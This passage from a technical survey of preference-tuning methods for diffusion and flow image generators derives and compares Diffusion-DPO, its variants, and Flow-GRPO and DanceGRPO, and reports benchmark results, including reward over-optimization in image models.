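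AIG is more reliable at restoring variety than at correcting a wrong reward, because the tuned model still controls the last steps, where the noise and excess detail that Zhang and colleagues saw would arise. Nevertheless, in a study with 36 participants and more than 1,500 votes, people rated AIG's images as better and more varied than DRaFT's, and as matching the prompt no less well. The study compared AIG only with unmodified DRaFT, so it did not test whether people would also prefer AIG to scaled LoRA weights.

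## Diffusion-DPO: learning from preference pairs through denoising errors

Unlike ReFL and DRaFT, direct preference optimization (DPO) needs no reward model, but its loss consists entirely of likelihoods, which the other two methods do not need. One argument for DPO in *The Principles of Diffusion Models* is that there is no reward model whose flaws training could exploit. In 2023, Wallace and colleagues adapted DPO to diffusion models by replacing the likelihoods with denoising errors. The loss of their method, Diffusion-DPO, can fall while the model gets worse at denoising both images in a preference pair.

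### From likelihoods to denoising errors

DPO starts from the ideal tuned model, $p^*\propto p_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$. Solving this for the reward gives

$$r(x_0)=\beta\log\frac{p^*(x_0)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_0)}+\beta\log Z,$$

where $Z$ is the normalising constant for the prompt. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference $r(w)-r(l)$, so $Z$ cancels. Putting the trained model in place of $p^*$ gives an implicit reward, $\hat r_\theta=\beta\log(p_\theta/p_{\mathrm{ref}})$, which is high for images that tuning has made more likely. Maximising the probability of the recorded choices then leads to the ordinary DPO loss, $-\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(w)-\hat r_\theta(l)\big)$.

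**Whole paths for finished images.** Like DPOK, Diffusion-DPO replaces the KL divergence between finished images with the path KL. The loss then contains the probabilities of whole denoising paths, averaged over the paths by which the tuned model could have reached each image. Each image's log-ratio becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_{p_\theta(x_{1:T}\mid x_0)}\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(x_{0:T})}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_{0:T})}\right]=\log\frac{p_\theta(x_0)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_0)}+\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(x_{1:T}\mid x_0)\,\Vert\,p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_{1:T}\mid x_0)\big).$$

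The last term is the same gap as in DPOK, but for a single image. If the tuned model reaches the preferred image by different paths, the loss can fall without the image becoming more likely.

**Jensen's inequality.** A path's log-ratio is a sum over $T$ steps, or $T$ times their average. Let $m_t$ be the margin at step $t$, meaning $\beta T$ times the preferred image's log-ratio for that step minus the rejected image's. The path loss needs the average margin over all steps before it applies the logistic function. Because $-\log\sigma$ is convex,

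$$-\log\sigma\big(\mathbb{E}[m_t]\big)\le\mathbb{E}\big[-\log\sigma(m_t)\big].$$

Diffusion-DPO minimises the right-hand side, an upper bound on the path loss that it can estimate from one random step per pair. This bound weights the steps differently from the path loss. With two steps whose margins are 3 and −1, for example, the loss of the average margin is 0.31, while the average of the two losses is 0.68. The step with the negative margin contributes 94% of that average's gradient.

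**Forward noising for the reverse path.** Nobody can sample the paths by which the model could have reached a given image. Diffusion-DPO therefore adds noise to the image, as in ordinary training. Stable Diffusion's network predicts the added noise $\epsilon$, so define its denoising error as $e_\theta(x_0)=\lVert\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\rVert^2$. Each step's log-ratio then reduces to a difference between two such errors, and the usable loss is

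$$\mathcal{L}=-\mathbb{E}\log\sigma\Big(-\beta T\omega_t\big[\big(e_\theta(w)-e_{\mathrm{ref}}(w)\big)-\big(e_\theta(l)-e_{\mathrm{ref}}(l)\big)\big]\Big),$$

with a weight $\omega_t$ for each time. Developers usually make $\omega_t$ constant and fold it into $\beta$ together with $T$, which is why $\beta$ is often in the thousands. Flow models use velocity errors in the same formula.

When the errors are weighted according to the sampler's noise schedule, their average change is the negative of the change in the image's ELBO. Because the ELBO is only a lower bound on the image's log-likelihood, raising the rejected image's error does not guarantee that the image becomes less likely.

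### A loss that falls while both images get worse

The loss depends only on the difference between the two error changes. Suppose $\beta T\omega_t=25$ and both errors start at 0.10. If training raises the preferred image's error to 0.12 and the rejected image's to 0.20, the loss drops from 0.69 to 0.13, even though the model now denoises the preferred image worse. If training instead lowers the preferred image's error to 0.08 and leaves the rejected image's at 0.10, the loss drops only to 0.47.

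Raising the rejected image's error can also improve the objective more than lowering the preferred image's error. The preferred image's error cannot fall below zero, and in practice it stays well above zero because the network cannot recover the noise exactly, while the rejected image's error has no upper limit. *PrefPI* (2026), which tunes a policy on its own episodes, describes this failure in a Diffusion-DPO baseline. It caps the rejected term and penalises any increase beyond the cap, one of several changes that together made training much more stable. For video models, *Reg-DPO* (2025) makes the same point about the gap between the two errors and adds ordinary supervised training as a regulariser.

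Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion-SDPO*, observed the failure while tuning Stable Diffusion 1.5. The margin widened as intended, but both errors tended to rise. The cause is that one set of weights denoises both images. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the two errors. A small DPO step of size $\eta$ changes the errors by about

$$\Delta e_w=-\eta\big(\lVert g_w\rVert^2-g_w\cdot g_l\big),\qquad \Delta e_l=\eta\big(\lVert g_l\rVert^2-g_w\cdot g_l\big).$$

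If the gradients point in similar directions and the rejected image's gradient is larger, the preferred image's error goes up. For example, if $g_w=(1,0)$ and $g_l=(2,1)$, the preferred image's error rises by $\eta$ and the rejected image's by $3\eta$, so the margin still improves.

*DenseDPO* (2025) describes a related failure in video models. In its setup, both videos in a pair start from partly noised copies of the same real video, so some regions stay close to the real footage. In those regions, the rejected video's training signal typically outweighs the preferred video's, and the model can "unlearn" the real data.

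Fu and colleagues' safeguard multiplies the rejected image's gradient by a factor $\lambda$. To first order, the preferred image's error does not rise as long as $\lambda\le\lVert g_w\rVert^2/(g_w\cdot g_l)$. In the example, this limit is 0.5, where the preferred image's error stays constant and the rejected image's error still rises by $0.5\eta$. If the two gradients do not conflict, $\lambda$ stays at 1.

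Computing the limit from the gradients of all the weights raised the time per update from 183 to 314 seconds. Fu and colleagues instead compare the network's two prediction errors as vectors, which keeps the time per update at 184 seconds and gives almost the same PickScore (0.2174 against 0.2176). Because this is an approximation, they shrink the limit by a safety factor $1-\mu$.

Training ran for 2,000 updates, each on 2,048 pairs. The table shows scores on the HPSv2 test prompts. "Supervised fine-tuning" in the table means ordinary training on the preferred images alone.

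| Method | SD 1.5: HPSv2 | SD 1.5: ImageReward | SDXL: HPSv2 | SDXL: ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.270 | −0.05 | 0.290 | 0.90 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.284 | 0.66 | 0.288 | 0.85 |
| Diffusion-DPO | 0.274 | 0.17 | 0.293 | 1.02 |
| Diffusion-DPO with safeguard | 0.283 | 0.62 | 0.294 | 1.03 |

On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the safeguard more than triples the ImageReward score, but supervised fine-tuning does slightly better on both measures. The two probably perform similarly because $\mu=0.9$ leaves the rejected image a tenth of the weight that the limit allows, so an update with conflicting gradients comes close to supervised fine-tuning. In the example, $\lambda$ falls to 0.05 and both errors decrease. Both errors also decreased in Fu and colleagues' safeguarded runs, though there the margin kept widening.

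On SDXL, with $\mu=0.6$, imitating the preferred images makes the model worse, and the rejected images are evidently useful. The training pairs come from Pick-a-Pic, the dataset used to train PickScore. According to Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization for Diffusion Model Alignment*, its images come from a beta version of SDXL and from Dreamlike, a tuned version of Stable Diffusion 1.5. These images are good examples for Stable Diffusion 1.5 to imitate but offer little to SDXL. The safeguard itself contributes little on SDXL.

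### Does the loss preserve variety?

Li and colleagues locate the problem elsewhere, in the direction of the KL divergence. They extend the loss from a pair to $K$ images drawn from the reference model. The rewards define one set of probabilities over these images and the model's implicit rewards define another, and the loss is the cross-entropy between them. As $K$ grows, its gradient becomes that of a forward KL,

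$$\mathrm{KL}(\hat p^*\Vert\hat p_\theta),\qquad \hat p_\theta\propto p_\theta^{\,\beta}\,p_{\mathrm{ref}}^{\,1-\beta},$$

taken over whole paths, where $\hat p^*$ is the reference model reweighted by the exponential of the reward. As in the watercolour example, a forward KL heavily penalises a model for dropping anything that the target distribution contains. If the network cannot represent the target exactly, it spreads its outputs over all the preferred modes and the space between them. Li and colleagues blame this for blurry or diluted images.

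This favors varied outputs, but Li and colleagues' own method, DMPO, reverses the divergence so that the model concentrates on the main mode. In their two-dimensional test, the preferred points formed two clusters in a ratio of 6 to 4. Diffusion-DPO moved away from the undesirable region but spread its samples fairly evenly, while DMPO captured the larger cluster, which is mode collapse if the goal is to cover both.

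DMPO raised Stable Diffusion 1.5's ImageReward on the HPSv2 prompts to 0.64, compared with 0.13 for Diffusion-DPO and 0.56 for supervised fine-tuning. The advantage was much smaller on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, at 1.287 against 1.278. None of these scores measures variety. Although DMPO reverses the divergence, its loss still depends only on the difference between the two error changes, so the loss can fall even when the preferred image's error rises. When Fu and colleagues trained with DMPO, the preferred image's error also drifted upwards, and adding their safeguard raised ImageReward from 0.32 to 0.71.

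Another two-dimensional experiment seems to contradict the forward-KL account. In *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance*, Jiang, Wen and Liu (2026) used eight clusters and labelled half as preferred. Diffusion-DPO deviated from the ideal distribution, and with long training it overfitted and lost modes.

The two results are compatible because the theorem assumes unlimited samples from the reference model. A real dataset has a limited number of pairs, usually with one label each. For a pair with one label, the loss keeps falling as the margin grows, so the best margin is infinite whatever the value of $\beta$. If raters had split 70 to 30 on that pair, the best margin would be $\ln(0.7/0.3)$, or about 0.85. DMPO sets a finite target of $\ln((1-\alpha)/\alpha)$, which is 4.6 at its usual $\alpha=0.01$. Part of its benefit may come from this target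 rather than from the reversed divergence.

### Removing the approximations

If the forward noising caused the failure, more accurate paths should help. *Inversion-DPO* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) obtains them by running a deterministic sampler backwards from each image to its starting noise. On SDXL, it raised PickScore to 0.232, compared with 0.227 for Diffusion-DPO and 0.223 for the original model. The score rose as the inversion became more precise, from 0.228 with 20 steps to 0.229 with 40 and 0.232 with 80. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, Inversion-DPO and Diffusion-DPO both scored 0.212.

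The improvement on SDXL and its dependence on the number of steps suggest that forward noising does some harm. But Inversion-DPO still only approximates the likelihood, because the derivation requires the tuned model's own paths while training inverts the reference model, and the two differ more as tuning proceeds. The loss also still compares a term for the preferred image with one for the rejected image. The model can therefore drift on both, as long as it drifts further on the rejected one, and PickScore cannot show whether it did.

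*Direct Diffusion Score Preference Optimization via Stepwise Contrastive Policy-Pair Supervision* (Kim, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) provides a more controlled comparison by training Diffusion-DPO and its own method, DDSPO, on the same pairs. The preferred image in each pair was generated from the full prompt, and the rejected image from the prompt with 40 to 70% of its words removed. Diffusion-DPO compares the network's prediction with the noise added to each image, whereas DDSPO compares it with the prediction of the original model, which receives the full prompt for the preferred image and the shortened prompt for the rejected one.

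| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | GenEval | FID (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.425 | 13.1 |
| Diffusion-DPO | 0.484 | 18.0 |
| DDSPO | 0.505 | 16.4 |

DDSPO improved GenEval further and reduced the damage to FID by about a third. Some of the remaining damage may not be real, since Kim and colleagues attribute part of the rise in FID to a mismatch between the training prompts and the test images. The reason for the improvement is also uncertain. DDSPO still creates its noisy images by forward noising and replaces only the targets. Its preferred term is the distance from the original model's prediction, which starts at zero and can only grow, so it penalises drift on preferred images. This penalty could explain the better FID even if accuracy did not improve.

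In *Refining Alignment Framework for Diffusion Models with Intermediate-Step Preference Ranking*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2025) change how steps are paired. They criticise D3PO, a variant of DPO that generates two complete paths, ranks the finished images and applies that ranking to every step. The path with the better final image does not always have the better intermediate images. The two steps in a comparison also start from different noisy images, and under some conditions this difference pulls the update towards the rejected path. Diffusion-DPO likewise compares noisy versions of two different images.

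TailorPO draws both candidates for the next step from the same noisy image $x_t$. It ranks them by the reward of a one-step estimate of the final image and continues from the better one. Both candidates therefore share the same predicted mean $\mu_\theta(x_t)$, and the gradient moves this mean in the direction from the rejected candidate to the preferred one.

This corrects the direction but doesn't limit how far the prediction moves. Suppose the images are single numbers, the reference model predicts 0, and the candidates are 1 (preferred) and −1 (rejected). Moving the prediction to 1 matches the preferred candidate. Moving it to 3 lowers the loss further, although the prediction is then twice as far from the preferred candidate as at the start.

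On prompts naming common animals, TailorPO reached an ImageReward of 1.20 when trained on that score, compared with 0.95 for D3PO. However, it needs a reward model to rank the candidates, and reward hacking reappeared. When Ren and colleagues trained a version that also follows the reward's gradient, using HPSv2 as the reward, HPSv2 rose from 27.51 to 28.03 and ImageReward from 0.65 to 0.92, but the aesthetic score fell from 5.79 to 5.45 and PickScore from 20.20 to 20.04. Training on any one of the other three reward models raised all the held-out scores.

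*Diffusion-APO* (2026) addresses another mismatch by training video models at the same noise levels that the sampler visits, and reports that this makes training more stable. Better approximations have improved scores in several settings, in DDSPO's case with less damage to image quality. But all of these losses are still relative, and none of the changes provides the guarantee of Fu and colleagues' safeguard, which to first order keeps the preferred image's error from rising.

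### The same failure with exact likelihoods

Experiments on ordinary language models, whose likelihoods can be computed exactly, can show which part of the problem comes from DPO itself. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) defines likelihood displacement as what happens when the log-probability of preferred responses falls while the preference loss steadily decreases. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found that DPO sharply lowered the likelihoods of both chosen and rejected responses on test data.

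The arithmetic resembles the denoising example. Suppose two responses each have a probability of 0.10, and training lowers the preferred one to 0.05 and the rejected one to 0.005. Their log-ratios are −0.69 and −3.00, so the margin has grown by 2.3 and the loss has fallen, even though the preferred response became less likely. This can happen without a surrogate for the likelihood because the loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios.

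In language models, displacement is more likely when the preferred and rejected responses are similar, just as it is in image models when their gradients are similar. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) found that a single update on one pair raised the probability of the preferred response and lowered that of the rejected one, as intended, but also raised the probability of other responses with similar meanings. The paper suggests that these effects on other responses can cause displacement when training combines many pairs.

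Diffusion models differ from language models in where the lost probability can go. A language model's probabilities sum to 1, so in the example other responses must gain 0.145 in total. This can be harmless if those responses are equally good, but it can also be severe. In tests with one-word answers, *Unintentional Unalignment* found that when the two answers had similar meanings, the words with the largest gains often meant the opposite of the preferred answer.

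Denoising errors have no fixed total, so the model can become worse at denoising every image at once. This lowers every ELBO without making any image more likely. Some of the rise in the preferred image's error may therefore come from a real loss of likelihood, as in language models, and some may come from a looser bound. Fu and colleagues' error curves cannot show how much comes from each.

### Over-optimization without a reward model

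Without a separate scorer, training raises the margin in implicit reward between preferred and rejected images. Over-optimization occurs when this margin keeps growing after the images have stopped improving. Detecting it requires comparing the margin with held-out scores or human judgments, because the loss still looks normal.

The best evidence in image models comes from Fu and colleagues' longer runs on Stable Diffusion 1.5. With plain Diffusion-DPO, HPSv2 and PickScore rose early and then levelled off or declined, and the images developed oversaturated colours and texture artefacts. With the safeguard, both scores kept rising and then stabilised at a higher level.

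PickScore was trained on Pick-a-Pic, which also supplied the preference pairs, so it should have kept rising if the model had only been exploiting the tastes of Pick-a-Pic's users. It stagnated, which suggests that the cause was the relative loss or overfitting. Overfitting is plausible because Fu and colleagues' standard run of 2,000 updates already goes through the roughly 850,000 pairs almost five times. The safeguard's success makes the relative loss more likely to be the main cause, although giving less weight to rejected images could also reduce overfitting.

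An exact likelihood evidently does not prevent over-optimization in language models. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that DPO did worse after training on a full dataset than after 100,000 examples. A fixed scoring model stood in for human judgment, so noise from human raters did not cause the decline. The paper suggests that overfitting to the training prompts was the cause, but does not test this.

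How the loss is weighted across timesteps can also matter. *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback* (2025) applied the Diffusion-DPO loss to a flow model for video and found that letting $\beta$ vary with the noise level led to "reward hacking and visual artifacts".

Jiang, Wen and Liu avoid long training altogether. Their method, PGD, tunes a model briefly with Diffusion-DPO and strengthens the effect during sampling:

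$$\epsilon_{\mathrm{PGD}}=\epsilon_{\mathrm{ref}}+w\,(\epsilon_{\mathrm{DPO}}-\epsilon_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

A second version, cPGD, trains one model on preferred images and another on rejected images, both with the ordinary denoising loss, so neither is trained to raise a denoising error. At each sampling step, cPGD adds the difference between the two models' predictions to the original model's prediction, and the user chooses how strongly to steer away from rejected images. Jiang and colleagues report that both versions achieved higher rewards, lower FID and more variety than Diffusion-DPO on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL.

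## Flow-GRPO: adding noise to a deterministic sampler

DDPO and DPOK need a sampler that draws fresh noise at every step, because the noise gives each step a probability. Newer image generators such as Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX are flow models, which developers normally run with an ODE sampler that adds no noise. In *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning*, Nahim, Khan and Ju (2026) describe much of the work on online reinforcement learning for flow models as a search for updates that avoid this problem.

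In May 2025, *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) and *DanceGRPO* (Xue, Wu and colleagues, 2025) proposed nearly the same method. Both switch to an SDE sampler during training and then proceed much as DDPO does. This gives every step an exact probability, but its value depends on how much noise the developers chose to add.

### Noise that leaves the distribution unchanged

Suppose a sampler follows the velocity $v$, and someone adds Gaussian noise with variance $\sigma_t^2$ per unit of time. Let $p_t$ be the distribution of noisy images at time $t$. The added noise spreads the images out, which changes the density at a rate of $\tfrac12\sigma_t^2\nabla^2p_t$. To compensate, the sampler can also push each image towards more probable ones, in the direction $\nabla\log p_t$ and with strength $\tfrac12\sigma_t^2$. This push changes the density at a rate of

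$$-\nabla\cdot\big(\tfrac12\sigma_t^2\,p_t\nabla\log p_t\big)=-\tfrac12\sigma_t^2\nabla^2p_t,$$

so the two effects cancel. At every moment, the noisy sampler has the same distribution of images as the deterministic one.

A flow model does not predict $\nabla\log p_t$ directly, but its velocity determines it:

$$\nabla\log p_t(x_t)=-\frac{x_t+(1-t)\,v(x_t,t)}{t}.$$

The numerator is the network's estimate of the noise in the picture. One can check this by inserting $x_t=(1-t)x_0+t\epsilon$ and $v=\epsilon-x_0$, which leaves $\epsilon$. A step of length $\Delta$ towards the clean image is then

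$$x_{t-\Delta}=\underbrace{x_t-\Big[v_\theta+\frac{\sigma_t^2}{2t}\big(x_t+(1-t)v_\theta\big)\Big]\Delta}_{\mu_\theta(x_t)}+\sigma_t\sqrt{\Delta}\;\epsilon.$$

A Flow-GRPO step removes more of the predicted noise than an ODE step does and replaces it with fresh noise. The result is a Gaussian with centre $\mu_\theta$ and standard deviation $s_t=\sigma_t\sqrt\Delta$, so its log-probability is again a squared distance.

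Liu and colleagues set $\sigma_t=a\sqrt{t/(1-t)}$ with $a=0.7$. When they lowered $a$ to 0.1, the samples varied too little and the reward rose slowly. When they raised $a$ far above 0.7, the noise ruined the images and training failed. Xue and colleagues used a constant $\sigma_t=0.3$ and found that higher values sometimes left visible noise in the tuned model's images.

The choice of $a$ also affects the KL penalty. For Flow-GRPO's schedule, the path KL weights the squared velocity difference by

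$$\frac12\Big(\frac a2+\frac1a\Big)^2\,\frac{1-t}{t}.$$

This has the same shape as the weight for the memoryless schedule of Domingo-Enrich and colleagues, which corresponds to $a=\sqrt2$. At $a=0.7$ the noise variance is a quarter as large, and the penalty for the same change in velocity is 1.6 times as large.

### The training objective

For each prompt, the current model generates a group of $G$ images, 24 in Flow-GRPO and 12 in DanceGRPO. Each image's advantage is its reward relative to the group:

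$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

Training then maximises DDPO's clipped objective, averaged over the group's images and their steps, minus an optional KL penalty of weight $\beta$. The main change from DDPO is that the mean and standard deviation are computed within each group, so the method need not track them for every prompt over time.

Flow-GRPO generates its training images in ten steps, compared with 40 at deployment. The ten-step images show colour drift and blurred detail, but the advantages depend only on comparisons between images in the same group. Using fewer steps made training more than four times faster without lowering the final reward.

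DanceGRPO trains on a random 60% of the steps and gives all images for a prompt the same starting noise. When Xue and colleagues used different starting noises for a video model, training became unstable and led to reward hacking.

### Reported gains, with and without the KL penalty

Liu and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on three rewards. Accuracy rose from 63% to 95% on GenEval, above the 84% they list for GPT-4o, and from 59% to 92% on rendering text. PickScore rose from 21.72 to 23.31. The table compares runs on the first two rewards with and without the KL penalty. Its last three columns are held-out scores on the DrawBench prompts. DeQA is a model that rates visible distortions.

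| Training run | Trained reward | DeQA | ImageReward | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 4.07 | 0.87 | 5.39 |
| GenEval, no penalty | 0.95 | 2.77 | 0.44 | 4.93 |
| GenEval, KL penalty | 0.95 | 4.01 | 1.03 | 5.25 |
| Text, no penalty | 0.93 | 3.66 | 0.58 | 5.13 |
| Text, KL penalty | 0.92 | 4.06 | 0.95 | 5.32 |

At nearly equal reward, the penalty prevented most of the damage. This is evidence against Liang and colleagues' view that a KL penalty mainly slows training, although the penalised runs did take longer. When Liu and colleagues trained on PickScore without the penalty, the held-out scores did not fall, but the pictures converged on one style and different seeds gave nearly identical ones. The penalty prevented this loss of variety too. Liu and colleagues chose its weight separately for each task and still saw occasional hacking on certain prompts.

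Xue and colleagues leave the penalty out by default because it made little difference in their tests. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, DanceGRPO raised HPSv2.1 from 0.239 to 0.365, compared with 0.297 for DDPO and 0.357 for ReFL. On HunyuanVideo, a text-to-video model, it raised a motion-quality score from 1.37 to 3.85.

But their runs also show signs of hacking. Models trained only on HPSv2.1 tended to produce what they call "oily" images, and different seeds tended to give similar pictures after tuning. FLUX's HPSv2.1 score rose from 0.304 to 0.372, while its GenEval score fell from 0.659 to 0.561. When the CLIP score was added as a second reward, GenEval rose to 0.687, though HPSv2.1 improved less, to 0.343. Since changing the reward reversed the GenEval loss under the same surrogate, the loss came mainly from the reward.

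### Why clipping fails to hold back good samples

As in DDPO, the upper clipping limit, $1+\varepsilon$, should restrain updates that make good images more likely, and the lower limit, $1-\varepsilon$, should restrain updates that make bad ones less likely.

*GRPO-Guard* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025; published at CVPR 2026) counted how often each clipping limit took effect in Flow-GRPO. Many ratios fell below the lower limit, but only at the final denoising step. No ratio exceeded the upper limit at any step, so clipping never restrained an update that favoured a good image.

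Their explanation starts from the formula for $\rho_t$, the ratio of a step's new probability to its old one. Let $\Delta\mu=\mu_{\mathrm{old}}-\mu_\theta$ be the change in a step's centre, and let $\epsilon$ be the noise drawn when the old model took that step. Then

$$\log\rho_t=-\frac{\lVert\Delta\mu\rVert^2}{2s_t^2}-\frac{\Delta\mu\cdot\epsilon}{s_t}.$$

The first term is never positive and the second averages to zero, so the average log-ratio is negative. Both terms grow in magnitude as $s_t$ shrinks, so the same change in the centre makes the distribution of log-ratios wider and shifts it further left at steps with little noise.

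The average log-ratio is negative in language models too, because it equals minus the KL divergence between the old and new distributions. Wang and colleagues are therefore only partly right to present the negative shift as a difference from language models. They also report an average ratio below 1, whereas a true probability ratio averages exactly 1 over the old model's samples.

The ratios in their data typically stay within 0.001 of 1, which suggests an explanation. Ratios this close to 1 would be surprising if the log-probability were a sum over tens of thousands of coordinates, but would be expected if the program averages over the coordinates instead. Averaging shrinks the random term far more than the shift, because the random parts of different coordinates largely cancel.

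If an update moves the centre of each of the 65,536 numbers in a compressed picture by 2% of the step's noise, the averaged log-ratio has a mean of $-0.02^2/2=-0.0002$ and a standard deviation of $0.02/256$, or about 0.00008. With the clipping range of 0.0001 used for Flow-GRPO, about 90% of the ratios fall below the lower limit, and fewer than one in 10,000 exceed the upper one. At a noisier step, where the same update might move the centres by only 0.2% of the noise, practically no ratio reaches either limit. Both results match the measured pattern.

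As a result, training can keep raising the probability of good images without restraint, but at the last step it often stops lowering the probability of bad ones. At the earlier steps, the limits are too wide to have any effect.

But broken clipping cannot be the only cause of hacking. *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models* (2026) points out that if the current and old models are always the same, every ratio is 1 and clipping does nothing, whatever its range. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that their correction cannot remove hacking that comes from the reward model.

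### GRPO-Guard's correction

The correction adds back the negative shift and multiplies by the step's noise:

$$\log\hat\rho_t=s_t\Big(\log\rho_t+\frac{\lVert\Delta\mu\rVert^2}{2s_t^2}\Big)=-\Delta\mu\cdot\epsilon.$$

The new quantity is centred on zero, and its spread no longer depends directly on the noise schedule, so one clipping range can serve all steps. However, it measures only how far the centre has moved towards or away from the sampled image, and is no longer a ratio of probabilities. GRPO-Guard also divides each step's loss by the length of the step. Gradient sizes differed across steps by a factor of about 20 in Flow-GRPO and about 2.5 after both changes.

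The next table compares the original methods with the corrected ones after equal numbers of updates, all without a KL penalty. The held-out score averages HPSv2, ImageReward and the newer scorer UnifiedReward, scaled so that the original model scores 1.

| Generator, method and reward | Trained reward: original method | Trained reward: corrected | Held-out: original method | Held-out: corrected |
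|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD 3.5 Medium, Flow-GRPO, GenEval | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| SD 3.5 Medium, Flow-GRPO, text | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| SD 3.5 Medium, Flow-GRPO, PickScore | 23.1 | 23.3 | 1.16 | 1.20 |
| FLUX, DanceGRPO, GenEval | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 1.02 |
| FLUX, DanceGRPO, text | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 1.02 |

Trained rewards are nearly equal within each row, so the higher held-out scores do not come from slower training. In four of the five rows, the correction removed most or all of the loss or added to a gain. In the fifth, GenEval on Stable Diffusion 3.5, it recovered only about a third of the loss.

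Reward hacking can also go unnoticed when average scores are good. A model trained with Flow-GRPO on PickScore had a held-out score of 1.16, but it generated nearly the same face for every seed and distorted body proportions.

The correction changes several things, including the clipping range and the learning rate. An ablation on text rendering helps separate their effects. Removing only the negative shift considerably slowed the fall in held-out scores, and equalising the spread across steps slowed it further. A different weighting of the steps, taken from TempFlow-GRPO, sped up training but made over-optimization start much earlier.

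Human raters compared 100 pairs of images on the GenEval and text-rendering tasks. Wang and colleagues report a clear preference for GRPO-Guard in image quality and overall, but make no such claim about how well the images match the prompt. With 100 pairs, a preference has to reach about 60% to be distinguishable from chance.

The supplement to *GRPO-Guard* compares the correction with a KL penalty of weight 0.04 on text rendering. The penalty slowed Flow-GRPO substantially, while GRPO-Guard learned faster. Adding the correction to a penalised run also raised its held-out score.

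This does not show that the correction protects images better than a penalty. When Liu and colleagues trained on text rendering with a penalty, ImageReward rose from the original model's 0.87 to 0.95. In GRPO-Guard's run without a penalty, it ended at 1.06, the same as the original model's. The two experiments used different test prompts, but GRPO-Guard's clearest advantage is still speed.

Flow models have this problem because their likelihoods cannot be computed. Language models do not share it in the same form. They output the probability of each token directly, so the scale of the ratio does not depend on a noise schedule chosen by the developers.

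### Training with noise and deploying without it

After training, developers usually go back to the ODE sampler. The choice of sampler makes little difference for the original model. In Liu and colleagues' comparison, 40-step images from the two samplers looked the same.

This agreement is no longer guaranteed after tuning. The conversion computes $\nabla\log p_t$ from the velocity, which is valid only if the velocity comes from learning to denoise the model's own distribution. Reinforcement learning changes the velocity to raise the reward and does not preserve this relation.

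If tuning adds $\delta$ to the velocity, the ODE sampler's direction changes by $\delta$. The velocity appears twice in Flow-GRPO's SDE sampler, so that sampler's direction changes by $(1+a^2/2)\,\delta$, or $1.245\,\delta$ at $a=0.7$. The SDE sampler also pulls images towards higher estimated probability, which partly undoes earlier shifts and so partly offsets the larger change in direction.

Sheng, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Sampler Stochasticity in Training Diffusion Models for RLHF*, calculated the net effect when each "image" is a single number drawn from a standard Gaussian. The reward is $-(x-1)^2$, so the best output is 1, and tuning can only shift the outputs. They found the optimum for the noisy sampler, then sampled the same model without noise.

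In one version, the noising process adds noise up to a standard deviation of $T$. With $T=10$, the usual amount of sampling noise and a negligible KL penalty, their formulas give an average output of 1 for the SDE sampler and 0.91 for the ODE sampler. For any penalty weight, the two samplers' average rewards differ by at most about $1/(2T)$, which is 0.05 here. In a second version, the noising process also shrinks the image. The bound is then about $e^{-T^2}/2$, where $T$ is the length of the process, which is 0.00006 at $T=3$.

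For general models they prove

$$\text{reward gap}\le L_r\,C\,\max(\eta,\eta^2)\sqrt{1+A}.$$

Here $\eta$ is the amount of sampling noise relative to the standard DDPM sampler, $L_r$ is the steepest slope of the reward, and $A$ is an upper bound on the average squared size of the network's output. The constant $C$ depends on the noise schedule and on how sharply the network's output can change. The bound shows how the gap can grow with the noise, but without values for these constants it does not guarantee a small gap in a particular image generator.

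Sheng and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 with DDPO on PickScore, at $\eta=1.2$, until the model collapsed. The table shows how much the noisy sampler outscored the deterministic one.

| Training step | 0 | 400 | 800 | 1,200 | 1,400 | 1,476 (collapse) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward gap | 0.160 | 0.102 | 0.057 | 0.006 | 0.020 | 0.564 |
| PickScore gap | 0.115 | 0.167 | 0.178 | 0.129 | 0.090 | 0.907 |

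The gap between the two samplers existed before tuning, so the finite number of steps and the imperfect network must account for part of it. As training went on, the gap nearly disappeared on ImageReward, which was held out, but did not steadily decline on PickScore, the trained reward. Both gaps widened sharply at the collapse, when the deployed sampler did much worse than the one used in training.

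In a separate 200-step run on ImageReward, also at $\eta=1.2$, the deterministic sampler's score rose from 0.32 to 0.92, while the noisy sampler reached 1.03. The deterministic sampler scored 0.84 after training with less noise ($\eta=1.0$) and 0.77 after training with more ($\eta=1.5$). The right amount of training noise can therefore improve results even though the deployed sampler adds none.

Sheng and colleagues also tuned FLUX with MixGRPO, which adds noise only within a sliding window of steps. The gap shrank towards zero, and at $\eta=1.2$ the deterministic sampler scored higher on ImageReward. They did not test Flow-GRPO. However, Xue and colleagues evaluated DanceGRPO with ODE samplers, so the gains they report remained after the switch to deterministic sampling.

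Before a collapse, the mismatch seems to lower reward slightly and do little other harm, though equal average rewards do not guarantee equally varied or natural images. The mismatch also stems from the missing likelihood. Developers of language models can usually train with the same random sampling they deploy, whereas a policy-gradient method of this kind cannot train with an ODE sampler.

### Dividing by the spread of the group

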